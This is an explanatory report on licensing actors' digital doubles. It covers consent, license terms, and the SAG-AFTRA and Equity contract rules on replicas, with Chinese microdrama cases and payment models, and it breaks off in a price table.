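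Written rules in the United States follow much the same idea. SAG-AFTRA's contract for commercials requires "clear and conspicuous" consent based on a reasonably specific description of the use, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. New York's Fashion Workers Act, which protects models, requires written consent that details the scope, purpose, rate of pay and duration of the use, as Murphy notes. China's Civil Code has generally required consent to use a person's likeness since 2021. In April 2026 the country's internet regulator published a draft rule on digital humans that would ban offering a recognizable digital version of a person without their consent, according to *短剧演员，开始“卖脸”* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 on microdrama actors who sell their faces.

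It is harder to tell whether an agreement was voluntary. For *As AI Takes Over Micro-Dramas, Will Actors Have to Sell Their Likenesses*, Tang (2026) interviewed Dai Zongqi, an actress in the Chinese studio town of Hengdian who hadn't booked a job in weeks. A director who wanted to license her face offered her a standard agreement and brushed her off when she asked to go over the terms. If she had signed, it would probably have counted as consent, even though she would have had little idea what she was accepting.

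A performer can agree to four different things. An actor who is open to offers, like one listed in a casting directory, has agreed only to hear them. An actor who agrees to a scan lets a company record her and perhaps build a double, but the company can't yet put it on screen. *2025 Commercials Contracts*, SAG-AFTRA's guide for members, distinguishes the consent a company needs before it creates a replica from the informed consent it needs before it uses one. SAG-AFTRA's (2026) consent form for commercials has one section for creating a replica and another for using an existing one. In either case, the producer must also fill in a section on the permitted uses.

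A license for one project allows the actor's digital double to be used in the film, game or advertisement it describes. Bruce Willis gave this kind of permission for the Megafon advertisement.

An actor can also agree to all future uses of her double, though nobody can know what those will be, since the scripts and perhaps the technology don't exist yet. Agreeing can make sense if she needs the money now and doesn't expect to mind later. But it is hard to say that she consented to each use, because she never had the chance to consider any of them.

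### iQiyi's artist library

A dispute in China shows how easily people confuse these agreements. On 20 April 2026, the streaming platform iQiyi presented Nadou Pro, a set of AI production tools with a database of performers, and announced that more than 100 had joined. Wu (2026) reported in *iQIYI's AI Artist Library faces growing storm as actors deny authorization* that iQiyi described them as "onboarded" and planned to build avatars from data they had authorized. The same day, the company that manages the actor Zhang Ruoyun's career said he had never signed any AI authorization and that legal action was under way. Representatives of Wang Churan, Li Yitong and Yu Hewei issued similar denials.

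iQiyi replied that joining showed only a willingness to cooperate on AI projects. Each project and role would still need its own negotiation and authorization, according to Jiang (2026), in *AI database to create actors' digital doubles fuels online debate*. "We are not currently licensing the likeness of actors," Liu Wenfeng, a senior vice president, said in AFP's *Outrage in China after streaming site debuts AI actor 'database'* (2026). He added that the actor would have to confirm the kind of drama and even the shot.

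If that is right, the library was a casting directory, and the denials don't contradict it, because an actor can be listed as willing to talk without having authorized anything. City News Service's *iQIYI's AI Actor Database Sparks Debate as Over 100 Artists Sign Up* reported that three of the actors, Zhang Ruoyun, Wang Churan and Yu Hewei, had not joined the database, and that some performers had issued denials because unverified lists online named them. Zhang (2026), in *iQiyi Overhauls Content Strategy With AI-Driven Creator Ecosystem*, counted 117 artists on the platform and quoted its assurance that it had included nobody without consent.

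None of these reports shows that iQiyi put anyone's face in a drama without permission. The problem was the launch. Critics told Wu's publication that words such as "signed" and "onboarded" made it unclear whether actors had expressed interest or given authorization, and most people who heard that 100 actors had joined an AI database would assume they had agreed to appear in something. iQiyi clarified that being listed was separate from taking a role, but not whether it would build a listed actor's double before any project existed. Scanning needs its own consent, because a company that holds a double can misuse or lose it.

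### A narrow grant and a broad one

Joey Wang, also spelled Wong, became famous in *A Chinese Ghost Story* in 1987 and retired from acting in 2004. In July 2026 she licensed her likeness to NetEase for its game *Tianxia*, but only as she looked in her twenties and thirties. Tang says the license limits use, covers a specific age range and lasts for a finite period, which Chinese media later reported as three years.

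The "moonshot" clause in Murphy's May 2026 handout for the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit has none of these limits and covers media not yet invented. If Wang had signed such a clause, NetEase could claim the right to show her at 70, cast her in a film or use her to advertise shampoo.

Murphy warned advertisers that with digital replicas "the moonshot won't fly", partly because of the three-part test that makes some replica terms unenforceable in California, New York and Illinois. Under the test, a performer with a lawyer can sign broad terms, but the sample clause would probably fail even then because it doesn't mention digital replicas. A version that did might well hold up.

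How specific a "reasonably specific" description has to be matters a lot for performers without a lawyer. Murphy gave four descriptions of the same imaginary toothpaste campaign. The broadest lets the company use the replica as the brand's mascot "in various fictional settings". In the narrowest, the mascot rides a giant toothbrush through space and shouts a slogan while dodging asteroids shaped like cavities. Murphy stressed that there was no precedent for how much detail is enough, though he thought a court might look to the examples in SAG-AFTRA's contract. The narrowest description is the safest for the advertiser, but even a small change to the script may require another signature.

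### Where and for how long the double may appear

A license should name the project. If it doesn't, a producer who paid for one supporting role may cast the double in the next series as well. In Chinese recruitment groups, 澎湃新闻 found one advertisement that promised to use the material "only for this project", while others offered to buy a face for a year or for life.

A license can also cover a fixed number of projects. In June 2026 the microdrama platform FlareFlow announced that it had licensed the likeness of the Brazilian footballer Neymar for 16 stories that mix live-action footage with AI, according to TodoTV News (2026). FlareFlow would presumably need a new agreement to make more, but the announcement didn't include the contract.

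A license needs a separate term for the kind of use, because a double can be used very differently in a film, a game and a conversation. *AI角色進劇組，藝人授權分身* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese article on licensed doubles, compares Wang's game deal with two others from Hong Kong. A double of the actor Eric Tsang answers fans' questions in several languages, including Cantonese and Japanese, and Lawrence Ng has licensed his face as it looked at 20 for an AI film. A license that simply permits "entertainment" could arguably cover all three.

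The medium is the channel that carries the result, such as cinemas, television or social media. When a new medium appears, lawyers fight over whether existing licenses cover it. Igor Stravinsky licensed *The Rite of Spring* to Disney in 1939 for *Fantasia*, and half a century later Disney sold the film on videocassette. His music's publisher sued, but in 1998 a federal appeals court held that the license was broad enough to cover video. An actor can avoid the same surprise by listing the permitted media in the license and reserving the rest.

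Territory matters most to stars who endorse different brands in different countries. If a license for a Japanese coffee advertisement doesn't mention territory, the company may also run it in Europe, where the star may have promised a rival not to advertise any other coffee. For online video, the license also has to specify whether the company must block viewers outside the licensed territory.

A license needs a date after which the company may not generate new material and a date by which it must take existing material down. With only the first, the company has to stop making videos but may leave the old ones online, which was one of the problems with Adam Coy's one-year deal. With neither, the company may keep using the double after the performer has changed careers, changed her political views or changed her mind about the license.

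An exclusive license stops the performer from making similar deals with anyone else. Buyers pay for this because a face that advertises every brand of phone doesn't help any of them much. Without an exclusivity term, the double may appear in a competitor's campaign the following month. A badly worded term is worse for the performer, who may think she has promised only to keep her double away from other game companies, then find that she can't act in a game herself. The term should therefore specify the type of product and whether it covers her own performances. Tang found that project-by-project licenses in China's microdrama business are commonly non-exclusive.

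### Control over what the double does

An actor who licenses a digital double isn't on set to refuse a line or ask for another take, so she needs the right to approve the script and the finished footage. Without it, she may first learn from the audience what her double did. Guo Yanmin, a professor at the Communication University of China, told Jiang that an AI-generated work keeps only the actor's face and voice, while the interpretation of the character belongs to the production team. Approval rights give the actor back a little control over that interpretation.

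Script approval alone isn't enough to protect an actor, because the software or the director determines how her double delivers each line. A look can make a harmless line cruel or flirtatious. But producers can fairly object to giving her unlimited approval of footage, because she could delay a finished film over a minor facial expression. A workable license sets a deadline for her response, specifies what happens if she misses it, and perhaps lets her reject footage only if it departs from what she approved.

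In November 2025, Michael Caine and Matthew McConaughey signed separate deals with ElevenLabs, an AI audio company, for synthetic versions of their voices, The Independent's *Matthew McConaughey and Michael Caine sign deal with AI company* reported. Caine joined the company's Iconic Marketplace, where businesses must "request approval" to use his voice, according to Speech Technology's *ElevenLabs Partners with Iconic Hollywood Actors*. Blex Media's *You can now license Maya Angelou and FloJo's voice* says that the talent or rights holder reviews each request and considers the content, usage and brand.

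But ElevenLabs also put Michael Caine's voice in ElevenReader, an app that reads text aloud, according to *Announcing partnership with Sir Michael Caine to newly launched Iconic Marketplace*. Listeners choose what they hear, so Caine can hardly approve each text. In effect, he has agreed to one project at a time in the marketplace and to a whole category of uses in the app.

A license can also ban specific uses, in case the approval process misses them. The Guangzhou lawyer Tang interviewed recommends banning pornography, false advertising and illegal material, with compensation if the company breaks the bans. Political uses belong on the list too, since a double that endorses a candidate can damage the actor's career even if the advertisement is legal. According to Murphy, SAG-AFTRA's commercials contract requires a producer to get extra consent before using a replica to show a performer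 nude or partially nude, or in a way that could offend a reasonable person.

A list of bans works badly as the only limit because it permits everything that nobody thought to ban. Coy's contract ruled out three uses, but it didn't rule out having the double announce disasters from the future. Listing the permitted uses is safer for the performer. *Rent your face for AI dramas?* (Li, 2026) reports that some Chinese platforms let people choose the types of content their faces may appear in. That is closer to a list of permitted uses, though its value depends on how broad the categories are.

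### Other models and other companies

A company needs to train a model on a performer to make some kinds of double, but it doesn't need to add her scans to a general model that anyone can use to generate anyone. If the license doesn't mention training, the company may argue that it can train on her scans. If it does so, her face may be very hard to remove from the model. Li Zhenwu, a Shanghai lawyer, warned in AFP's report that once a platform trains its models on an artist's image, data leaks and unauthorized further training are hard to rule out. SAG-AFTRA's 2025 commercials contracts contain the first restrictions on using performers' work to train AI models, according to the union's *Member Message Important Commercials Contracts Voting Information*.

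A company that sublicenses a double passes some of its permission on to another company. Some businesses depend on this. The Star described how a customer of the video platform Synthesia picks a face, a language and a tone, then types in a script. The performer's words are therefore written by someone she has no deal with. A performer who wants to avoid this needs a ban on sublicensing, or at least a right to approve each new user and a rule that her limits bind them too. The license should also cover a sale of the company, or her double may end up with a business she would never have dealt with.

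### How the license ends

Withdrawal means ending the license early. A performer with no right to withdraw may have to let a company keep using her double after it has broken its promises, or sue to stop it. A right to withdraw for any reason would put off most buyers, because a film they are financing could lose its lead halfway through. Licenses can instead allow withdrawal for specific reasons, such as a breach, missed payments or a scandal at the company. Buyers also want to be able to end a license early, and Murphy advises advertisers to stagger their payments and include a right to terminate if the replica terms turn out to be unenforceable.

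Withdrawal often applies only to the future. ElevenLabs' *Image and Video Terms* work this way, though they cover material that the company's users generate rather than stars' licenses. A user who has shared that material publicly can later opt out of having it sublicensed, but opting out doesn't affect sublicenses the company has already granted. A performer with a similar license could withdraw and still see her double in new advertisements from an earlier sublicensee.

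The license should also require deletion and list the scans, the backups and any model trained on them, because a promise to delete "the performer's data" might cover only the recordings. ElevenLabs deletes raw recordings after three years of inactivity but keeps models derived from them, according to *What ElevenLabs's Terms Actually Say* on Terms.Law, a lawyer's website. 林 recommends that a production team record in advance who will shut down the accounts, models and source material when a collaboration ends, because otherwise each company can assume that another has done it.

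If a license doesn't mention death, the performer's heirs and the company are left to argue over whether it continues. The performer can have it end at her death, let it run to its original date, or give a named person the right to approve new uses. Robin Williams went further and barred commercial use of his image for 25 years after his death. ElevenLabs' marketplace has the voices of Maya Angelou and Alan Turing. Turing died in 1954, long before voice cloning existed, so any permission for his voice has to come from someone who can only guess at what he would have wanted.

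### An invented example with one commercial and three more requests

Suppose a film star licenses her double to a coffee company under SAG-AFTRA's commercials contract. The license covers one commercial for the company's instant coffee, in English, on American television and websites, for one year. The star approves the script and the finished commercial. The company may not sublicense the double, use it in politics or train other models on it. After the commercial succeeds, the company asks her for a sequel, a dubbed version and a chatbot, none of which the license covers. If the license had included a moonshot clause, the company would have argued that it already had permission for all three.

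The license's project term covers only one commercial, so the company needs a new agreement for the sequel. It could have avoided this by asking for broader consent at the start, because the union contract lets the star consent to later commercials in advance. The Joint Policy Committee bargains for advertisers and their agencies, and its *Client Alert 2025 JPC SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts* (2025) lists the conditions. The star must have agreed to a reasonably specific description of the new performance. The sequel must be for the same advertiser and product line, and production must begin within the original commercial's maximum period of use, which limits how long the company can run it. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), she can give this consent in the rider to her employment contract or in a separate signed document.

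If the maximum period were one year and her license described a second commercial set in a ski lodge, the company could start producing it in the tenth month but not in the fourteenth. It also couldn't use that commercial to sell a coffee machine from another product line.

The license doesn't allow the Spanish version for Mexico, because it covers only a commercial in English, shown in the United States. Even if the company showed the dubbed version only to Spanish speakers in Texas, it would probably need her consent to make her double speak Spanish. The union contract requires additional consent before a producer uses a replica to change a performer's "physical traits", and Murphy's handout quotes official guidance that lists language as an example, alongside eye color and skin color. The company could instead hire a Spanish-speaking actor to record over her voice, without changing her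 face. That looks more like ordinary dubbing than a new performance by the double, but she would still have to agree because the license covers only English.

The chatbot would answer customers' questions in the star's voice on the company's website. The license allows the commercial to appear there, but it doesn't cover a chatbot, which is a different kind of use. A short amendment would be hard to write because several other terms assume a finished commercial. The star can't approve a script that the software writes during each conversation. The ban on politics would cover a question about an election but not one about a heart condition, and nobody would review either answer before the customer heard it. The company may also need an outside AI developer to run the chatbot, which the ban on sublicensing could prevent.

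A chatbot license would therefore need rules for the chatbot's behavior instead of script approval. According to 林, the toy company Hasbro has begun to license its fictional characters this way, with terms on their personality, voice and limits in conversation. The star could ask for a list of permitted subjects, regular access to transcripts and the power to switch the chatbot off. She would then be consenting to limits on what the chatbot can say, and accepting some risk that it breaks them.

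## What the actors' union contracts require

A star and a coffee company can agree to almost any license if no union contract applies. But if the company has signed a union contract, the terms can't be worse for the star than the union's minimum.

SAG-AFTRA (2023) listed informed consent and pay for digital replicas among the gains of its 118-day strike. Both requirements apply whether a producer makes the replica on set or from other material. Performers also won the right to refuse a producer's use of their name and features in a prompt for a generative model.

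SAG-AFTRA members ratified the current film and television contract on 4 June 2026, with 91.42% of returned ballots in favor, according to the union's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). The contract runs until June 2030. Its replica rules build on those in SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), a memorandum of agreement with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the studios. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes about a dozen changes to the 2023 rules.

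### The two kinds of replica

Under the 2023 text, a replica counted as employment-based only if the performer had physically participated in making it. A studio could therefore build a double from footage it had already shot and argue that the performer had taken no part in making it. Under the 2026 terms, a replica that a studio makes from a film's own footage, without a scan, also counts as employment-based.

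To count as independently created, a replica has to play a character in a film that hasn't employed the performer in that role. The definition applies regardless of who built the replica, so it covers both a studio that copies an actor from her old films and one that rents a finished double from her. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024), a bulletin for members, gives the example of a replica that a performer owns and licenses to the producer. A double made from the scans in CAA's vault would fit this example well.

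A replica keeps its original type. If a studio first made it for a particular film, it remains employment-based, according to the bulletin. If an actor obtained a copy of the studio's replica and licensed it through her agency, the stricter rules on reuse would therefore still apply.

### Notice and consent

A producer must give a performer 48 hours' notice of a scan, or notify her at hiring if the scan is less than 48 hours away. She must sign or initial her consent separately from the rest of her contract, so the producer can't hide it among the other terms. Under the 2026 terms, the producer also needs an "articulable business reason" for the request, but doesn't have to volunteer it.

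The producer needs the actor's further consent to use the replica, and that consent must include a reasonably specific description of the use. Under a large exception, the producer doesn't need this consent for the film that employed the actor if the material remains "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". Suppose an actor plays a scene in which her character argues with her sister and walks out. The exception probably lets the producer use her replica to have her leave by a different door, but probably not to have her slap the sister.

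The 2023 wording would have let the studio write the slap into a new draft afterward and cite that draft as the script. Under the 2026 terms, a script counts only if the performer received it by the last day she performed the scene.

Producers also don't need consent for routine post-production work, such as changes to costume, timing or pitch. The 2023 text excludes stunts that would seriously endanger a person and scenes in which nobody could recognize the performer, such as when the character wears a mask.

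Before using an independently created replica, the producer needs the performer's written consent, again with a reasonably specific description of the intended use. The performer has to sign the document herself, so a signatory studio can't rely on the signature of an agency that licenses doubles from a catalog. A broad license she signed years earlier probably isn't enough either, unless it describes the part.

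### Reuse, dubbing and death

A studio can't use an employment-based replica in another film, a game or an advertisement without getting the performer's consent again and bargaining separately. It generally can't ask for that consent when it hires the performer, which is when she has the most reason to agree.

The contract makes an exception for planned series of films. A studio that hires an actor for the first part of a trilogy can get her consent for all three films at once if it describes how it will use her digital replica in each. But her consent for each sequel is valid only if the studio also employs her on that film or she dies before its production starts.

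Since 2023, producers have been free to use a replica to make a performer appear to speak another language without her consent, including by altering her voice and lip movements. The 2026 terms require consent for this, but only for films that start principal photography on or after 1 July 2027.

A performer's consent to a use of her digital replica continues after her death unless she explicitly limited it in writing. If she never consented, the producer has to ask whoever controls her rights, or the union if that person can't be found.

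### Strikes, stolen files and sales

The union conceded in a 2024 bulletin that a producer who obtained consent before a strike could keep using a replica during it, within the limits of that consent. This was a serious weakness because a strike works by withholding actors' labor. The 2026 terms ban using a replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work.

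Producers must also limit access to replicas to people with a legitimate business need and make commercially reasonable efforts to prevent copying. A producer that sells a replica remains responsible for compliance with the contract's protections. It can pass this responsibility to the buyer only if the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer promises in writing to follow the rules and accept arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a court case.

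Performers also use arbitration to enforce the replica rules, and the 2023 text limits the remedy to money. An actor who wins may be paid for a scene she never approved, but she can't use arbitration to have the scene removed from the film.

### Minimum pay

Time spent being scanned counts as work time if the performer is already working for the producer that day. If the scan takes place on a separate day, she generally gets at least a day's pay, or half a day's pay if the producer chose the date to suit her and the session lasts no more than four hours.

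If a studio uses an employment-based replica of an actor in scenes she would otherwise have performed, it has to pay her for the days she would have worked. The producer estimates the number of days in good faith. She gets nothing extra if her existing fee would have covered the work, or if the replica only alters a scene she performed, such as by moving her from the front seat of a car to the back. If the studio reuses the replica in another film, it must pay at least the daily rate for a performer. If it reuses the replica in a medium with its own SAG-AFTRA contract, the minimum in that contract applies instead.

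Until 2026, independently created replicas had no minimum rate. A studio needed consent and had to bargain over the fee, and it owed pension and health contributions on top. The 2026 terms make the daily rate the minimum. That rate rose 3% in July 2026, from $1,246 to about $1,283. The studio also owes residuals, which are further payments when a film is shown in new markets, if the same performance by a person would have earned them.

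This is a low minimum for a leading role. The Association of Talent Agents describes it as the minimum payment for using the replica and doesn't mention multiplying it by days of work. If it is a flat payment, a studio could offer an actor about $1,283 to use a rented double of her in ten days' worth of scenes. If the studio instead employed her at the daily minimum and used her replica for ten extra days' worth of scenes, it would owe her about $12,830. A star would refuse the lower amount, but an actor who badly needs the money might accept it.

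Schedule F covers actors who receive a large flat fee for a film. The 2023 text doesn't require studios to pay these actors extra for replicas, even when a studio reuses the replica elsewhere. Reuse still requires the actor's consent, though, so agents can demand a fee in return.

### When a studio wants a synthetic performer

Since 2023, studios have had to notify the union and bargain over the use of synthetic performers in human roles, and people expected SAG-AFTRA to ask for more in the 2026 negotiations. Under a proposal nicknamed the "Tilly Tax", after Tilly Norwood, a production using a synthetic performer would have paid into a fund what a union actor would have earned in the role. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the studios rejected it because they considered such use still hypothetical.

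The union and producers agreed to a principle that strongly favors human performances. Producers stated that they don't intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*, this commitment is in a memorandum of understanding. If a producer breaks it, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than a human actor would have earned.

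The producer has to show that a synthetic performer adds "significant additional value" beyond what an actor could provide, either in person or through a digital replica. The contract doesn't define "significant additional value". Because the comparison includes replicas, the test can treat a licensed double as a human performance.

If a studio says a fall from a burning tower is too dangerous for any stunt performer and therefore needs a synthetic performer, the 2026 terms also require it to explain why a digital replica of a real actor couldn't be used instead. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's national executive director, told TheWrap that replicas and synthetic performers have very similar capabilities. He said the main difference is that a replica is based on a union performer who has to consent and be paid.

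If Crabtree-Ireland is right, a producer will rarely be able to justify using a synthetic performer by what it can do on screen. He suggested that a character who is artificial in the story might be an exception. It is less clear whether a producer could justify one by its lower cost. The test refers to value to the film, which makes savings a weak argument, but a producer could reply that the savings paid for better scenes elsewhere, and an arbitrator would have to decide.

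The contract's wording is softer than a ban, since "do not intend" describes a plan and replication only "may be considered" human performance. Delay may deter producers more than the principle does. Crabtree-Ireland expects the negotiation and any arbitration to take about a month, a long time for a production that has already booked its stages and cast.

The 2023 text also covers characters that have part of a real actor's face. If a producer names an actor and one of her facial features in a prompt, and the resulting character has her recognizable eyes or mouth, the producer must get her consent and bargain with her. The rule depends on the prompt, so a producer who got the same eyes without using her name could avoid it.

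The "significant additional value" test gives studios a reason to license real actors' doubles, which should help agencies that already store scans. It helps actors less when they would have auditioned for a part but the studio licensed someone else's double instead.

### A signatory studio rents a double

When a signatory studio licenses a double through an agency, the clause on independently created replicas usually applies. It requires the studio to get the performer's signed consent to a described use and to pay at least the daily rate, plus any residuals. These requirements apply even if the agency made the scans or the performer owns them. The rules on 48 hours' notice and paid scanning time don't apply to the agency's own session, because no producer is employing the performer.

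The studio could still dispute whether the clause covers three kinds of part:

- The double appears as the actor herself, perhaps in a comic cameo. The definition requires a character, so this use seems to fall outside it, and she would have to rely on her license and her right of publicity.
- The studio has already hired the actor for the role and uses her agency's scans to avoid a scanning day. The double can't be independently created, because the studio employs her in that role. It may not be employment-based either, because the scans are older than the job. An arbitrator would probably treat it as employment-based, since the studio built the double for this film and the 2026 terms no longer require a scan.
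- The film is a biography, a docudrama or a satire that the First Amendment protects. The contract then doesn't require consent for an independently created replica.

The exception for biographies is the most worrying for a famous performer, because it could cover a whole film about her life. But a studio relying on it would have to be confident about the constitutional question, which courts have answered differently from case to case.

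### An advertiser rents a double

For commercials, signatory advertisers and their agencies follow a separate contract, which SAG-AFTRA (2025) and the Joint Policy Committee revised in a memorandum dated 8 May 2025. According to SAG-AFTRA's summary of the deal, the coffee company from the earlier example would need the star's consent and would owe 1.5 times the session fee (the basic payment for a day of filming), plus the usual fees for holding and running the commercial.

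DLA Piper reports that a signatory must give 48 hours' notice before a performer provides services to create or use a replica. How this notice works is less clear when the replica already exists and the performer doesn't have to turn up. The payment rule very likely covers an agency's double, because the union's summary applies the rule to any use of a replica to generate a performance, and the contract's consent form has a section for existing replicas.

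The union contract covers a commercial only if a company that has signed the contract is responsible for the production, and the main doubt is whether one is. A brand often hires an advertising agency to make its commercials. If neither the brand nor the agency has signed, the star can rely on her license and state law but is not guaranteed a union minimum.

### A game company rents a double

Game companies have their own contract, the Interactive Media Agreement. Members ratified the current version in July 2025, after a strike over AI that began a year earlier. It requires consent and disclosure when a company uses a digital replica, and lets performers suspend their consent to new material during a strike. According to Technology Law's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, the agreement's treatment of AI is the most notable change from the previous contract.

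The game contract should therefore cover a double that a signatory game company licenses from an agency. If a film studio made the double and wants to put it in a game, the film contract's reuse clause requires new consent and at least the game contract's minimum pay.

Even a performer's written permission may not be enough for a game company, as a dispute over *Fortnite* showed. In May 2025 its publisher, Epic Games, added a Darth Vader character that talked with players in an AI version of James Earl Jones's voice. Jones had permitted such a copy before his death, and his family approved its use in the game. Players soon got the character to swear, and Epic had to fix the problem.

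Within days, SAG-AFTRA filed an unfair labor practice charge with the National Labor Relations Board against Llama Productions, the Epic subsidiary that had signed the union's contract. The union complained that other union actors had been imitating Jones's Vader in games for years, and that the company had replaced their work with AI without notifying the union or bargaining over it. The union didn't challenge the family's right to license the voice.

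Jones's family could permit the use of his voice, but it could not waive the union's separate right to bargain for the actors who imitated him. A company in Epic's position could reply that no actor had ever held live conversations with millions of players, so the software hadn't taken anyone's job. That argument is reasonable for the live conversations but weaker for ordinary recorded lines, which sound-alike actors had already been performing.

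It is unclear how the charge ended. The union and the game companies reached a new contract soon afterward, but it didn't establish whether Epic had broken the law. The safest course for other companies is to notify the union before using a licensed double for work its members already do.

SAG-AFTRA still presents Jones's arrangement as a good example. Montañez Romero (2026) reported in *La IA divide a Hollywood* on 12 November that Crabtree-Ireland had cited it as an authorized replica during a debate with Dan Neely, chief executive of Vermillio. Crabtree-Ireland said that using a performer's voice or likeness requires informed consent, control over the use and fair pay if the purpose is commercial. He also repeated the union's objections to synthetic performers and to training on actors' work without permission.

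This is the union's latest known position on licensed replicas. Crabtree-Ireland wasn't responding to the agency scheme reported three days earlier, and SAG-AFTRA has made no known statement about that scheme. His three conditions suggest the union would accept it if each performer approved the uses and received fair pay. The *Fortnite* charge suggests the union would also want to bargain when a double replaces other members.

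### A non-signatory microdrama producer rents a double

SAG-AFTRA's contracts don't bind microdrama companies that haven't signed them, so those companies can pay less than the union minimum and ask for the right to use an actor's face in perpetuity.

The union can put pressure on its own members instead. Its Global Rule One forbids them to work, or agree to work, for an employer without a union contract wherever SAG-AFTRA has a national agreement. The rule clearly covers an actor who works on set. It is less clear whether it covers one who licenses an existing double, because she might not perform any services. The union could argue that the double's performance is her work in another form. It has an obvious interest in doing so, because members could otherwise license their doubles to companies they are forbidden to act for.

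Some microdrama producers have signed union contracts. SAG-AFTRA's *The Long and Short of Verticals* (2026) reports that the Los Angeles studio Knockout Shorts signed in February 2026, and that the streaming platform CandyJar began making union microdramas the same year. A performer can therefore check whether a company has signed before she negotiates.

According to the Association of Talent Agents, large studios that belong to the AMPTP currently make microdramas under a new media supplement, which leaves pay open to negotiation and omits some of the usual terms. It is therefore uncertain whether the new daily minimum for a rented double would apply. If a studio starts making microdramas on more than an experimental basis, the union can ask for talks. If the talks fail, the 2026 terms provide only that the union may publish recommendations for performers who negotiate alone.

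The rule on selling replicas could also help in a few cases. If a signatory studio sold an actor's employment-based replica to a microdrama company, the studio would remain responsible unless the union had approved the transfer. The rule doesn't help an actor whose agency licenses her double directly to the company, because no signatory ever owned the double.

### A technology firm rents a double

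A technology firm that licenses a star's voice for a reading app or chatbot usually falls outside all these contracts. The film contract applies only to producers who have signed it, and its definition of an independently created replica requires a character in a film or series. The technology firm usually hasn't signed, and a chatbot that talks to customers as the star herself isn't playing such a character.

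A technology firm can choose to sign its own agreement with SAG-AFTRA. The union's 2024 bulletin mentions one with Replica Studios, an AI voice company, that included rules on storing replicas when the film contract had none. If a technology firm supplies a double to a signatory studio, the studio still has to follow the film contract, whatever the firm's terms allow.

The 2026 terms also include a clause on licensing old films for AI training. If a studio is paid to license its films to an unaffiliated technology firm that wants to train a commercial model for the public, the studio must notify the union and, on request, discuss the deal. They can discuss pay for performers, but the clause doesn't guarantee any or require performers' consent. The clause doesn't apply when a studio trains its own private tools on its films.

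SAG-AFTRA's summary of the commercials contract describes a stronger rule, under which companies can't use performers' data to train AI without consent. An actor may therefore have more control over AI training on her commercials than on her films.

### Equity's agreement with Pact

British performers have no general right of publicity, so a union contract could make a bigger difference to them than to a star in California. In November 2026, Equity announced protections under an agreement with Pact, the trade body for UK film and television producers. The agreement's central AI rule requires producers to get permission for each project that uses an actor's digital replica, so they can no longer obtain "blanket consent", according to Cedar News' *Actors in UK to get more rights over their ‘digital replicas’* (2026).

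This is close to SAG-AFTRA's rule that a studio needs new consent to reuse a replica in another film. SAG-AFTRA's contract allows advance consent for a planned trilogy, but it is unclear whether Equity's has a similar exception. It is also unclear whether the British agreement covers a double that an actor made outside any production and then licensed through an agency. If it covers only replicas that producers make during a job, it would not cover the kind of license that CAA arranges for its clients.

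C21Media's *Union Equity secures UK-first AI protections for performers* (2026) reported that Equity described the protections as the first collective ones for performers in UK film and television. That is true only if one excludes the earlier, narrower agreement described in Morning Star's *Equity agrees major new television deal in Wales on pay and AI*, which covers programs that independent producers make for S4C, the Welsh-language broadcaster. The Pact deal would reach far more performers.

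In an indicative ballot in December 2025, almost all the Equity members who voted said they were prepared to refuse digital scanning on set to secure AI protections. Such a ballot doesn't authorize industrial action, but it put considerable pressure on producers by showing that a refusal to be scanned was a realistic threat.

The Pact agreement was still an offer when Equity announced it. Almost 8,000 members could vote on the three-year deal, and Equity recommended that they accept it, as Creamer reported. EconoTimes' *UK Equity Members Covered by Pact Film and TV Deals to Vote* (2026) reports that minimum fees for films with budgets above £50 million would rise by 24.1% over three years, with 17% in the first year. The deal also included new limits on requests for self-taped auditions. Members had to accept or reject all of it together, so someone could vote for the pay while thinking the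 AI rules too weak.

The ballot closed at noon on 30 November. Its result is still unconfirmed, so it is unclear whether the rule against blanket consent will take effect.

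## How the money from a digital double is divided

Union contracts set only the minimum that a signatory must pay for a digital double. For pay above that minimum, and for work the contracts don't cover, the performer and the buyer must agree on the amount and what triggers a payment. The trigger can matter more than the amount because neither side knows at signing how often the buyer will use the double.

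### Ways to pay

A flat fee is a single payment that covers every use the license allows. The performer keeps the money even if the buyer never uses the double, but gets nothing extra if it becomes a hit. Tang reported that the director who approached Dai Zongqi, the actress in Hengdian, offered her a flat fee of 500 yuan (about $74) for a year. Dai worked out that this came to 42 yuan a month.

A fee per use shifts the risk of low demand to the performer. Sixth Tone's *Chinese Users Find Little Money in ‘Selling’ Their Faces to AI* (2026) describes people who had received few or no requests months after listing their faces on licensing platforms. Wang Jinlin, a model in Guilin, joined a platform called ActID in May. She says buyers there typically offer 500 to 1,000 yuan for commercial use, but by October no studio had asked for her. By July, about 300 ActID users had agreed to let AI productions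 use their faces, and the platform had placed about ten of them, according to PCWPlus' *Kínában már bárki bérbe adhatja az arcát AI-sorozatokhoz*.

Some American voice actors can also choose to be paid per use. Narrativ, a platform that licenses voice replicas for audio advertisements, has an agreement with SAG-AFTRA under which performers oversee each use and are paid for it.

A producer can pay a performer for each day of work that the double replaces. The performer then earns nothing if the double isn't used, and her pay depends on the producer's estimate of how long the scenes would have taken to shoot.

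With a revenue share, the performer gets a percentage of what the product earns. Both sides lose if it fails, but the performer has to rely on the buyer's accounts. A share of profits is especially risky in film, where a studio can deduct so many costs that a successful film shows no profit. A share of total receipts is safer, and the performer should have the right to audit them. Revenue shares suit chatbots, which may hold thousands of conversations a day and have no obvious unit of use.

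An advance combines these approaches. The buyer pays a sum at the start and deducts it from later fees or revenue shares. If the advance is non-refundable, the buyer bears the risk that the double goes unused, and the performer still gains if the double does well. In return, the buyer usually wants a lower rate per use.

### Reported prices

Few prices are public, and most come from China's microdrama business in 2026. The lowest is in Beijing News' investigation *AI短剧人脸交易与授权风险调查* (2026), which found faces on sale from 50 yuan.

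| What the buyer gets | Price | Reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joey Wang's younger likeness in one game for three years | A "seven-figure sum" | September 2026 | Tang |
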